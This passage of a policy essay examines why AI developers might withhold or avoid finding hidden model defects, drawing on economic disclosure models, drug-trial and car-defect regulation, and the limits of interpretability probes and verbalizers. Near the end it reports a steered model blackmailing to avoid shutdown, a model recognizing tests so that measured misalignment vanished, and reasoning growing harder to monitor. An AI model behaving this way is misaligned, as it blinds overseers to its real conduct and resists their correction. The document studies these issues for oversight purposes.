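All of this is theory, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The closest evidence is OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rivals evidently respond to signs of progress, but a rumor about mathematics doesn't show how they would respond to a safety warning.

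### From dangerous capabilities to defects

Ding's model concerns dangerous capabilities, whereas a hidden defect is usually something an AI system does badly. A company has no reason to hurry when it learns that its rival's X-ray software relies on which hospital took the image rather than on the lungs. In Ding's model, B would not accelerate after such a report, so *K* would drop out of A's decision and advanced laboratories would report as often as others. Fear of speeding up a rival is therefore a poor reason to stay silent about most defects.

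Some defects do suggest progress. If a model's internals show that it recognizes tests without saying so, rivals may conclude that the model is unusually capable. Disclosing such a finding could send the signal that Ding describes, and the developers with the most advanced models would have the most reason to withhold it.

The gain from reporting, *b*, is probably smaller for hidden model defects than for software vulnerabilities. Defenders who hear of a software vulnerability can patch it themselves, which also protects the laboratory, but customers who hear of a hidden defect can't repair the model. They can check its work more carefully or stop using it, and the developer loses money if they stop. Ding also assumes that the evidence is verifiable, but outsiders without access to a model can't verify a claim about its internals.

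The argument for a confidential channel applies better to hidden defects. It requires only that the audience that harms the developer is different from the one that uses the information. Most of the harm from disclosing a hidden defect comes from press coverage and prospective customers, while a regulator, or a hospital already using the model, could act on a private report. The drawback is that nobody outside the channel learns of the defect.

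### Safety research that stays inside the company

The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* extends the case from single findings to whole lines of research. It uses the term "safety hoarding" for a laboratory's choice to withhold important safety research for commercial reasons. Its author was confident that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less confident about why.

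Several of the suggested motives are reasons to withhold good news. A developer known as the only safe one can win corporate customers, and it would lose that advantage if it published its methods. If lawmakers later tighten the rules, a developer that has kept its methods private can comply sooner than its rivals.

Two other motives for silence apply directly to hidden defects. A developer may find a technique that would make its models safer but decide that it costs too much to use. Publishing the technique would lead people to ask why the developer doesn't use it. A developer may also withhold a paper that describes a problem without a solution, because such a paper looks bad. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the author that these papers were much harder to publish there. If companies generally work this way, the defects least likely to become public are the ones nobody knows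 how to fix, which customers most need to hear about.

The author concedes that more ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research. Researchers are short of time, and a good paper takes a long time to write. Many results are small improvements that hardly seem worth writing up. Some work should stay private, such as details of how to get around a model's safeguards.

Accounts from current and former staff don't settle how much unpublished research developers are deliberately withholding. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks is published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback against publishing it. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had become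 wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. An Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even when publication hurt the company commercially. Anthropic says in its description of its voluntary commitments that it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks.

Companies' publication records are not much better as evidence for this view. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that business incentives increasingly shape the research priorities of leading AI companies, and found that only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation. But the figure for academic papers was only 6 percent. Since universities don't sell models, commercial motives can't account for much of the neglect.

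The clearest evidence of hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. The essay cites interviews, published by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025, on why companies in that industry are reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. One said that everybody hopes to have the only dataset with the secret information in it. The motive may be weaker for developers of language models. A company has to show that its self-driving cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety knowledge helps it reach the market sooner, but language model developers face no such test.

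What would help depends on whether the main obstacle is lack of time or commercial interest. The essay proposes outlets for quick, tentative results that don't need a full paper. These would help a researcher who has found a defect and has only an afternoon to describe it, but not a company that expects to lose customers if it describes the defect.

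## The view that a duty to disclose would make developers look less

A law could require developers to report what they might otherwise keep to themselves, but critics point out that a company can also obey such a law by knowing less. A developer that never checks its hiring model for bias has nothing to report about bias. This is strategic ignorance, the choice not to look for a flaw because knowing about it would hurt the company. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever they found.

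Interpretability work is easier to skip than most testing. Whatever the law requires, companies will check how well a language model answers questions before selling it, but they can sell it without ever examining its activations.

### Why a seller might prefer not to test

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is sound and 60 if it is defective. The chance of a defect is 0.3, and nobody, including the seller, can tell whether it is defective without a test that costs 5. An untested product is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 on average.

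Under a duty to disclose, a seller that has tested must publish the result, so buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They pay that seller 88. A seller that tests gets 100 if the product is sound and 60 if it isn't, which also averages 88, but the test costs 5. Sellers therefore don't test, because testing would leave them with an average of 83 instead of 88.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers still pay 88 when a seller says nothing. A seller that tests can publish a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and get 88. After paying 5 for the test, it makes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 88 − 5 = 91.4 on average. That is more than the 88 it would get without testing, so every seller tests.

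But the price of 88 for silence cannot last. Once buyers realize that every seller tests, they conclude that a silent seller has found a defect, and they pay 60. A seller can't prove that it hasn't tested, so an untested product also sells for 60. Testing brings in 83 on average, so sellers keep doing it, although they would all be better off if nobody tested.

So a law against hiding defects keeps buyers from learning of any, though they would learn of all of them without the law. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985, *Quality Testing and Disclosure*) found this paradox in a more general model, in which sellers fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in that model, so cost can't explain why they don't test. Under a duty to disclose, buyers can believe that a seller who reports nothing doesn't know its product's quality, and they pay that seller the price of an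 average product.

The outcome depends on what the test costs. If buyers pay *s* to a seller who discloses nothing, testing raises a seller's average income by 0.7 × (100 − *s*). In a market where nobody tests, *s* is 88 and the gain is 8.4, so a test costing 10 would not be worth buying, and buyers would be right to keep paying 88 to sellers who disclose nothing. If everyone already tested, *s* would be 60 and the gain would be 28, so the same test would be well worth buying. A market with voluntary disclosure could settle into either pattern.

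The outcome also depends on whether every seller can test. Suppose half can't. If the other half test and hide any defects they find, a silent seller's product is worth an average of (0.5 × 88 + 0.15 × 60) ÷ 0.65, or about 81.5. Testing is still worth its cost of 5, but buyers now pay 81.5 for some products that the seller knows are worth 60. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found a defect or couldn't test, and the same uncertainty stopped the unraveling in Dye's model. This case is closer to the market for AI models than one where every seller can test.

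### Polinsky and Shavell's model

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built the standard model of this trade-off. Each firm makes a different product that may harm its buyers. Everyone knows how expected harm *h* is distributed across products, but nobody knows *h* for a particular product. A firm can pay to find out, which costs some firms more than others. A customer buys if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm the customer expects from it.

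Let π(*h*) be a firm's profit when buyers expect harm *h*. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that looks has to reveal what it finds, so looking is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

A firm's gain from knowing the risk was zero in the simple example, but here it is positive because the firm can choose a better price. The gain is still usually too small. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so some firms don't look when they should.

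When disclosure is voluntary, let *H* be the harm that buyers expect from the product of a silent firm. A firm that has looked reveals *h* if it is below *H* and otherwise says nothing. Looking is then worth the extra profit from good news, averaged over the odds *f*(*h*):

∫ [π(*h*) − π(*H*)] *f*(*h*) d*h*, from *h* = 0 to *h* = *H*

Polinsky and Shavell prove that looking for defects is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is required, so more firms look. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that looks can keep bad news to itself, and a firm that doesn't look does worse than it would under a duty because buyers suspect it of hiding something.

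For information firms already have, a duty to disclose is better, because buyers hear the bad news and stop suspecting firms that really haven't looked. But the duty also leaves firms with less information to share. Either effect can be larger, and Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a neat set of conditions that determines which.

Their case for voluntary disclosure depends entirely on firms publishing good news. Firms that investigate their products only because they are allowed to stay silent will hide the bad news they find, so buyers gain only when a product turns out to be safer than expected. The argument is therefore weaker for hidden defects in AI models, because developers have little credible good news to publish about them.

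More looking could still help if developers repaired the defects they found without disclosing them, but the model leaves out repair. Without repair, or some other use for the result, testing can be a waste. In the simple example, the average product is worth 88 whether or not anyone tests it, so a test costs 5 and adds nothing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain in a working version of their paper that this result relies on sellers capturing the full benefit of a sale, which gives them the right incentive to look.

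### When a developer would look anyway

Suppose the seller in the example can repair a defective product for 10 and convince buyers that the repair worked. Even with a duty to disclose, a seller that tests makes 100 − 0.3 × 10 − 5 = 92 on average, compared with 88 if it doesn't test. Testing is more profitable as long as the repair costs less than about 23. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage developers from looking for flaws that are expensive to fix, or that they can't prove they have fixed.

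Developers may also suspect a defect before they look for one. A company that trained a model on old hiring decisions has reason to think the model is biased. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, study this problem using the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. If the owner would have to show buyers a surveyor's report, the owner may not hire a surveyor, because without a report buyers will assume the house is average. When the information would help the buyer prevent damage, the owners who most need to investigate don't do so. Owners of better houses pay for surveys only to distinguish their houses from the rest.

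Bar-Gill and Porat propose a rule under which sellers must disclose what they know only after the contract is signed. The seller has already secured its price by then, so it loses less from bad news, and the buyer can still act on the news. Sellers would investigate more than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they never had to disclose. The rule works only if the buyer can't cancel in response. It would therefore work better for AI customers with long contracts than for those who pay by the month and can leave.

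They also point out a difficulty with leaving disclosure voluntary. A buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and if the law requires an honest answer, the seller then has a duty to disclose. A large company buying an AI model could ask the developer the same thing, and the developer's incentive to stay ignorant would return without any new law.

### How liability changes the result

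Polinsky and Shavell also consider liability for the harm firms cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. In the model, courts set the standard of care correctly and firms meet it, so they never pay. Buyers bear the harm, as they would with no liability, and all the earlier results still hold.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind how risky a product is, so bad news doesn't reduce sales, and a legal duty to disclose makes no difference. Firms still have a reason to look for risks, because knowing how much they will owe helps them set prices.

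A strictly liable firm even gains by reporting bad news if the warning lets customers take care and reduce the harm, because the firm then owes less in damages. For example, a hospital warned about its X-ray software could have a radiologist check the doubtful cases.

As with a warranty, this works only for harm that victims notice, and a job applicant rejected by a biased model will usually never know about the bias. The theoretical model also leaves out that, under actual liability law, evidence that a company knew of a danger can count against it in court, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out.

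### Adding a duty to test

The main reply to the worry about strategic ignorance is that the law can require testing as well as disclosure. In the example, every seller would then pay 5 for the test and publish the result, and none could profit from ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose what they find. They doubt that a government can do this, because regulators don't know what testing costs each firm.

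Existing duties to test products tend to be limited. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

A duty can work well when a regulator chooses the study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes approves a drug on the understanding that the company will study it further. *Study* (2026), a news item from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes research which found that companies completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them and published the vast majority of the results. In these cases the FDA was reviewing a particular drug and could specify the question it wanted answered.

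A rule could require a developer to run probes for a list of concepts on the version of a model it is about to release, using specified texts, and to keep the results. An inspector could check that the developer had done this, but would find it much harder to check that the developer had done it well. A developer that wanted to find nothing could train a weak probe, or apply it to a layer of the model where the concept is hard to read. The list would also miss any flaw its writers hadn't thought of.

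Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers can reveal flaws that nobody listed in advance, but a rule requiring their use is harder to write. Two honest teams that train sparse autoencoders on the same model may find different features. A rule on verbalizers would have to specify how many transcripts to sample, and nobody knows how many are enough. A developer could also sample the required number while avoiding the transcripts most likely to show a problem.

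If developers choose the tests, they may settle on simple pass/fail ones. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, predicts that such tests will dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide. According to the paper, a regulator could improve on that outcome by raising the standard for a pass. But the regulator would need a scale on which to set that standard, and interpretability has no agreed scale.

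A regulator could instead test the developer's search team. An outside evaluator could train a flaw into a copy of the model, as Hubinger and colleagues did with the year trigger, and see whether the team finds it. This would measure skill instead of hours worked, and the developer couldn't pass by running probes designed to fail. Success would still be imperfect evidence, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and the team might try harder during an inspection than usual.

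### Clinical trials

The best evidence on how firms respond to disclosure duties comes from medicine. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires drug companies to publish the designs and results of many clinical trials, including failed ones. Stricter rules took effect in 2017.

Companies did cut back on trials after the 2007 law. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, followed company-sponsored drug projects from 2002 to 2012 and found that companies became about 5 percent more likely to suspend a project after the law and started fewer new ones.

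To separate the law's effect from other changes, such as the financial crisis, Hsu and colleagues compared diseases studied mainly by companies with diseases that many academics studied. Medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in a public database. Academics want to publish, so a lot of information was already available about the diseases many of them studied. The law should therefore have made the most difference for diseases studied mainly by companies, and suspensions did rise more for those diseases.

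The evidence suggests that this happened because companies were learning from one another's failures and so had less reason to repeat them, although it looks like strategic ignorance. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project when its rivals dropped theirs, as one would expect if it saw an opening in the market. After the law, it was more likely to drop its project when rivals dropped theirs, especially if they had published the details of a failure.

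In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found that companies reported more but worked more slowly under the 2017 rules. Their figures mostly concern Phase 2 trials, which give an early indication of whether a drug works.

| Measure | Before the 2017 rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed Phase 2 trials with results disclosed within two years | 68% | 78% |
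| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials reported | 60% | 75% |
| Successful Phase 2 trials reported | 85% | 92% |
| Median time to complete a Phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites per Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | about 8 | fewer than 4 |

A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at when companies started trials. After 2017, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. Companies seem to have been waiting to see their rivals' results.

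If every AI developer had to publish what it found inside its models, each might save money by letting a rival search first for a flaw that they probably share. Searches would then start later, and the first developer to look would bear most of the cost. This would be a drawback of a duty to disclose, but it would not come from fear of bad news, and a duty to test by a fixed date would largely prevent it.

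Neither study is a good test of strategic ignorance, because a company can't sell a new drug without trials and so has to run them whether or not it must publish the results. Optional research, such as the studies of side effects in Dranove and Jin's example, would be a better comparison with interpretability. They present that example as a prediction of theory, without evidence that drug companies have behaved this way.

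The evidence that firms report late, or never, is much stronger. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the public database. In March 2026 the agency wrote to remind more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their obligations. Jennifer Kao separately studied more than 147,000 trials and found that only 30 percent reported results within two years, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Drug companies reported at a rate about 25 percent lower than public sponsors did.

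Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* that the FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day but appeared not to have fined anyone in the previous five years. Lawyers who advise sponsors say some may have forgotten the deadline or not known about it. The agency has continued to send letters. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that Duchesnay and Addex received formal notices in October.

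A duty that companies often ignore can still reveal problems. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* found that after the 2007 law the FDA received more reports of side effects and faulty products from the affected companies, and that the companies recalled more drugs and devices. But Hsu and colleagues found that serious side effects became less frequent for drugs from the companies most exposed to the law. Both findings may be true, because published results can prompt doctors to report problems they would otherwise have missed, while companies drop their riskier drugs.

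Hsu and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects on health, and found that improved drug quality was associated with an 8.76 percent reduction in years of healthy life lost to disease. They estimated that in areas where drug development slowed, matching the investment in faster-growing areas would have cut these losses by 8.27 percent, or 7.6 million years. These are rough comparisons between groups of diseases, but they suggest that the harm from slower research could be about as large as the benefit of safer drugs.

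### Vehicle defects

Congress passed another reporting law in 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford Explorers and caused fatal crashes. It requires carmakers to regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counts of death and injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs. Most of this information comes from customers, so carmakers can't avoid receiving it.

Carmakers can still fail to pass the information on. In January 2015 the agency fined Honda $70 million, partly for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years. Honda blamed mistakes in data entry and programming. The company already had these claims, so its failure to report them doesn't suggest that it looked for fewer defects.

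A second duty is easier to avoid. A carmaker must tell the agency about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, so it can gain time by not reaching a conclusion. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014 for reporting a faulty ignition switch years late. The agency's investigation found a 2008 training presentation that advised employees not to use words such as "defect" in writing and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. Employees who followed this advice could still look for faults, but their reports would have made it harder to tell what they had concluded.

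An AI developer could do the same by describing a probe result as an "interesting direction" and never deciding whether it shows a defect. A rule that covered raw results would be harder to avoid than one that applied only after the developer reached a conclusion. But customers rarely complain about hidden defects, so most of those results would still exist only if the developer chose to look.

### Research inside social media companies

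Evidence from social media comes closer to showing that a company looked less for problems. No general law required Facebook to publish its research on its users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents, including research in which teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. The company faced hearings in Congress and years of bad publicity over its own researchers' findings.

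In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about what happened next. They alleged that lawyers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said the company had suggested that researchers make sensitive work less risky by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their messages, or by describing their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

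Both accounts could be true. A company can approve many studies and still block the few most likely to embarrass it, and the number of studies doesn't show which questions researchers weren't allowed to ask. The allegations come from a small group of employees, and nobody can say how much research Meta would have done without the leak.

If the allegations are right, fear of leaks and lawsuits made Meta more cautious about looking, even though it had no duty to publish. AI developers already face both risks, so some may be avoiding certain questions now, and a duty to disclose would add to the existing incentive to do so. But Meta's critics had its research to quote and little from its rivals. If every developer had to disclose, the one that looked hardest would be less likely to take all the blame, which could partly offset the added incentive.

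## The view that interpretability findings are too uncertain to report as defects

A developer that looks hard for hidden defects may still have only a probe result, or a few lines of text from a verbalizer, and not know whether this evidence indicates a real flaw. On this view, developers often stay silent because they are genuinely uncertain, and announcing a defect that may not exist would mislead people.

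False alarms cause harm. A hospital might drop X-ray software that works better than its replacement. A regulator with a small staff might spend months on an imaginary flaw while a real one goes unexamined. The developer might retrain a sound model and make it worse. Buyers who have heard several false alarms will also take the next warning less seriously, though it may be true.

If developers reported everything their tools flagged, most reports could be wrong. Suppose a developer checks a model for 1,000 possible defects, of which 20 are real. Its tool catches 80 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag 16 real defects and 49 that don't exist, so about three-quarters of its findings are false, even though the tool gives the right result in about 95 percent of its checks.

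In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability research has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing result from a trained model therefore means little until researchers have tried the same method on an untrained one.

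### Three standards for a finding

Lee and colleagues would like developers to use interpretability to evaluate models, but only once its claims meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning researchers who repeat the work find the same mechanism, including on somewhat different inputs. It should also be predictive, meaning researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in situations they haven't tried. Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards.

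| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the parts of the input a model weights most | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These grades are a position paper's judgments of whole families of methods. A particular finding can deserve a higher grade than its family if researchers back up the probe's results with steering and with tests on new inputs.

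The paper's translation example shows why a single method is often not enough. Suppose that in a model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that determines whether the Spanish translation of "The doctor lost a stethoscope" comes out masculine. They could interpret it as a "doctor" neuron, which would mean the model is biased, or as a "male" neuron, which would not. Switching the neuron off changes the translation either way. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because both interpretations are reproducible.

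A developer can test whether a neuron represents gender or occupation by trying new sentences. If the neuron responds to a male nurse but not to a female doctor, it probably represents gender. Until the developer runs this test, it doesn't know whether it has found bias.

The same confusion occurs in real models. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat transcripts but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model named the color of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect on it. But when the model wrote the color codes used in web pages, suppressing the second feature changed the code for green to the code for blue.

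The researchers then assembled ten groups of look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given output. It scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, which are usually the basis for naming a feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it influenced. The researchers chose these groups to be confusing, so the usual labels are probably more accurate than this for most features. But a developer who relied on a label alone could easily attribute a defect to the wrong feature.

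### When a probe adds something to the answer

Some of the most alarming findings are that a model "knows" something it doesn't say. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied how often that description is right. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether a conclusion followed from its premises in 1,200 problems. In half of them, a single change of meaning made the conclusion invalid. The model answered yes every time, so it was right on half the problems. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on forms of argument that the probe had not been trained on.

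A misplaced cutoff explains the model's bad answers, which a developer could have reported as the model hiding what it knew. A language model gives each possible next word a score and, in the simplest setup, outputs the word with the highest. Let *m* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so that the model answers yes whenever *m* is above 0. It was above 0 on all 1,200 problems, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. But *m* tended to be higher when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the problems by *m* gave an AUC of 0.887. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the model's output scores, but the cutoff was too low for the answers to reflect it.

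When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff from 0 to about 2.93, a number they fitted on other forms of argument, the model's accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. The probe's accuracy was 89.8 percent, so the badly set cutoff accounts for about 31 of the 40 points of apparent hidden knowledge between the model and the probe. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the scores back toward the cutoff.

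In larger models, the probe added very little to the scores:

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy using the scores and a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle one's because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".

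The probe's score also partly reflected something other than logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, presumably because some of the altered conclusions looked implausible on their own. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In that case, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

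The results were worse for probes when models wrote their own conclusions. A classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted whether the 4-billion-parameter model was right with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Anyone who had published only the probe's result would have attributed to the model's internals information that was available from its text.

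This is a good reason to be cautious about explaining why a model fails, but a weaker reason to stay silent. The small model approved 600 invalid arguments, and a developer could have reported that without any theory about hidden knowledge. The cause still matters for the repair, because a bad cutoff can be fixed by changing one number, while fixing real concealment requires access to the model's internals. A little concealment did remain, since the probe was right on 63.4 percent of the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. The study used artificial tasks and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it can't show how much concealment there is in the models most people use.

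### Findings in words

Verbalizers raise a different doubt, because a description can be false and still rebuild the activation well. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested one publicly released verbalizer and found that changing a true statement to a false one often left the rebuilt activation the same, and that as few as 2 percent of the specific claims affected it. A good reconstruction score is therefore evidence for the gist of a description but almost no evidence for its details. Those details often determine whether there is a defect, such as whether the model relied on an applicant's sex or on the applicant's previous job.

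More training doesn't solve this by itself. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training with the standard method made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative method kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Dingeto instead trained the model under study so that a separate probe could check certain facts chosen in advance. The probe then ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, up from 0.82. This check is useful, but it covers only the chosen facts.

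Anthropic now expects less of interpretability in the near term. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team used to try to fully understand models by breaking them into parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Putting a model's internal activity into words has gone better. Tools that do this already feed monitors Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

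That last judgment gives skeptics a fair point, but a tool too weak to be the main defense can still be good enough to justify a second look, and Anthropic evidently thinks its monitors are worth running. The alternatives are also getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers that wait for certainty about a model's internals will have less and less other evidence to rely on.

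Some researchers expect the uncertainty to shrink. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cases such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars had discouraged early researchers. Cammarata blames most of these cases on fixable problems in old models and tools, and calls this a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't establish what it causes, as the two features for green showed.

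### Reporting a finding along with the doubts

One reply is that a developer can report an uncertain finding as uncertain. Drug regulators, for example, accept reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients without asking for proof that the drug was responsible. One report is weak evidence, since people fall ill for many reasons, but a cluster of reports can justify a study.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because thousands of doctors can independently notice a rash, while often only the developer can examine a closed model's internals. Reports about AI models won't accumulate in the same way, so each one has to include more evidence.

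A second test can remove most of the false findings. Suppose the developer that flagged 16 real defects and 49 imaginary ones runs another test with the same error rates on all 65. It will confirm about 13 of the real defects and only two or three of the imaginary ones, so 84 percent of the remaining findings will be true. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Running the same verbalizer twice doesn't meet this condition, and two different tools may both mistake "male" for "doctor" if they use the same sentences. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published what their verbalizer had found in Claude Opus 4.6, they backed up the case studies with other interpretability techniques and with changes to the prompts.

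How sure a developer should be depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that a finding is true, *L* the harm that a true warning would prevent, and *C* the harm that a false one would cause. Warning people does more good than harm when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is nine times *C*, a 10 percent chance that the defect is real is enough to justify reporting it. Stating the doubt also lowers *C*, because a hospital that hears of a possible flaw can test its software before deciding whether to drop it. But the developer bears much of *C* in lost sales, while other people bear most of *L*, so a developer that counts only its own losses will demand far more certainty than its customers would want.

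Developers already publish tentative results when writing for other researchers. Anthropic asks readers of its May 2026 update to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting. One unflattering result concerns Claude Haiku 4.5, which generally refuses to take part in a fictional blackmail scenario. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made the model blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but strengthening similar-looking features did not.

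For an outsider to weigh a finding, the report would need to contain:

- A claim precise enough to fail a test. "The model may be biased" is too vague. "Suppressing this feature changes how the model ranks otherwise identical male and female applicants" is something another team can check.
- The version of the model, the texts the developer used and how it chose them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a finding from chat transcripts should hold for medical records.
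- How many concepts, layers and transcripts the developer searched before it found this result. One hit in three tries means much more than one in a thousand.
- The results of simpler methods, including the same analysis on a network with random weights, the model's own output scores and the visible features of its text.
- What happened when the developer changed the representation, including the inputs on which the change did nothing or caused other damage.
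- Other explanations that fit the evidence, and every check that failed.
- The developer's confidence in each part of the claim. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends grading claims about a model's internals by reliability instead of trusting them all equally. A developer might be sure that a feature affects hiring decisions and unsure whether it stands for sex.
- What the developer did about it. A company that delayed a release because of a finding evidently took it seriously.
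- Who else checked the finding, what they could see and whether the developer could edit their conclusions.

A review by METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, shows how briefly a report can cover the last of these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) takes two paragraphs to explain how far readers can rely on it. It states at the top that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". It adds that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but redacted nothing, and that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not change the conclusions.

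A full report of this kind takes time, so a developer can't write one for every odd probe result. It could write full reports only for findings that survive a second check or would be serious if true, and keep a short record of the rest. Each full report should state the claim and the developer's confidence in it in plain words at the start, where customers will see them.

### Telling honest doubt from convenient doubt

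Developers benefit from doubting findings that their models are defective, so outsiders need some way to tell whether the doubt is sincere. The best test is whether a developer demands equally strong evidence for reassuring findings.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

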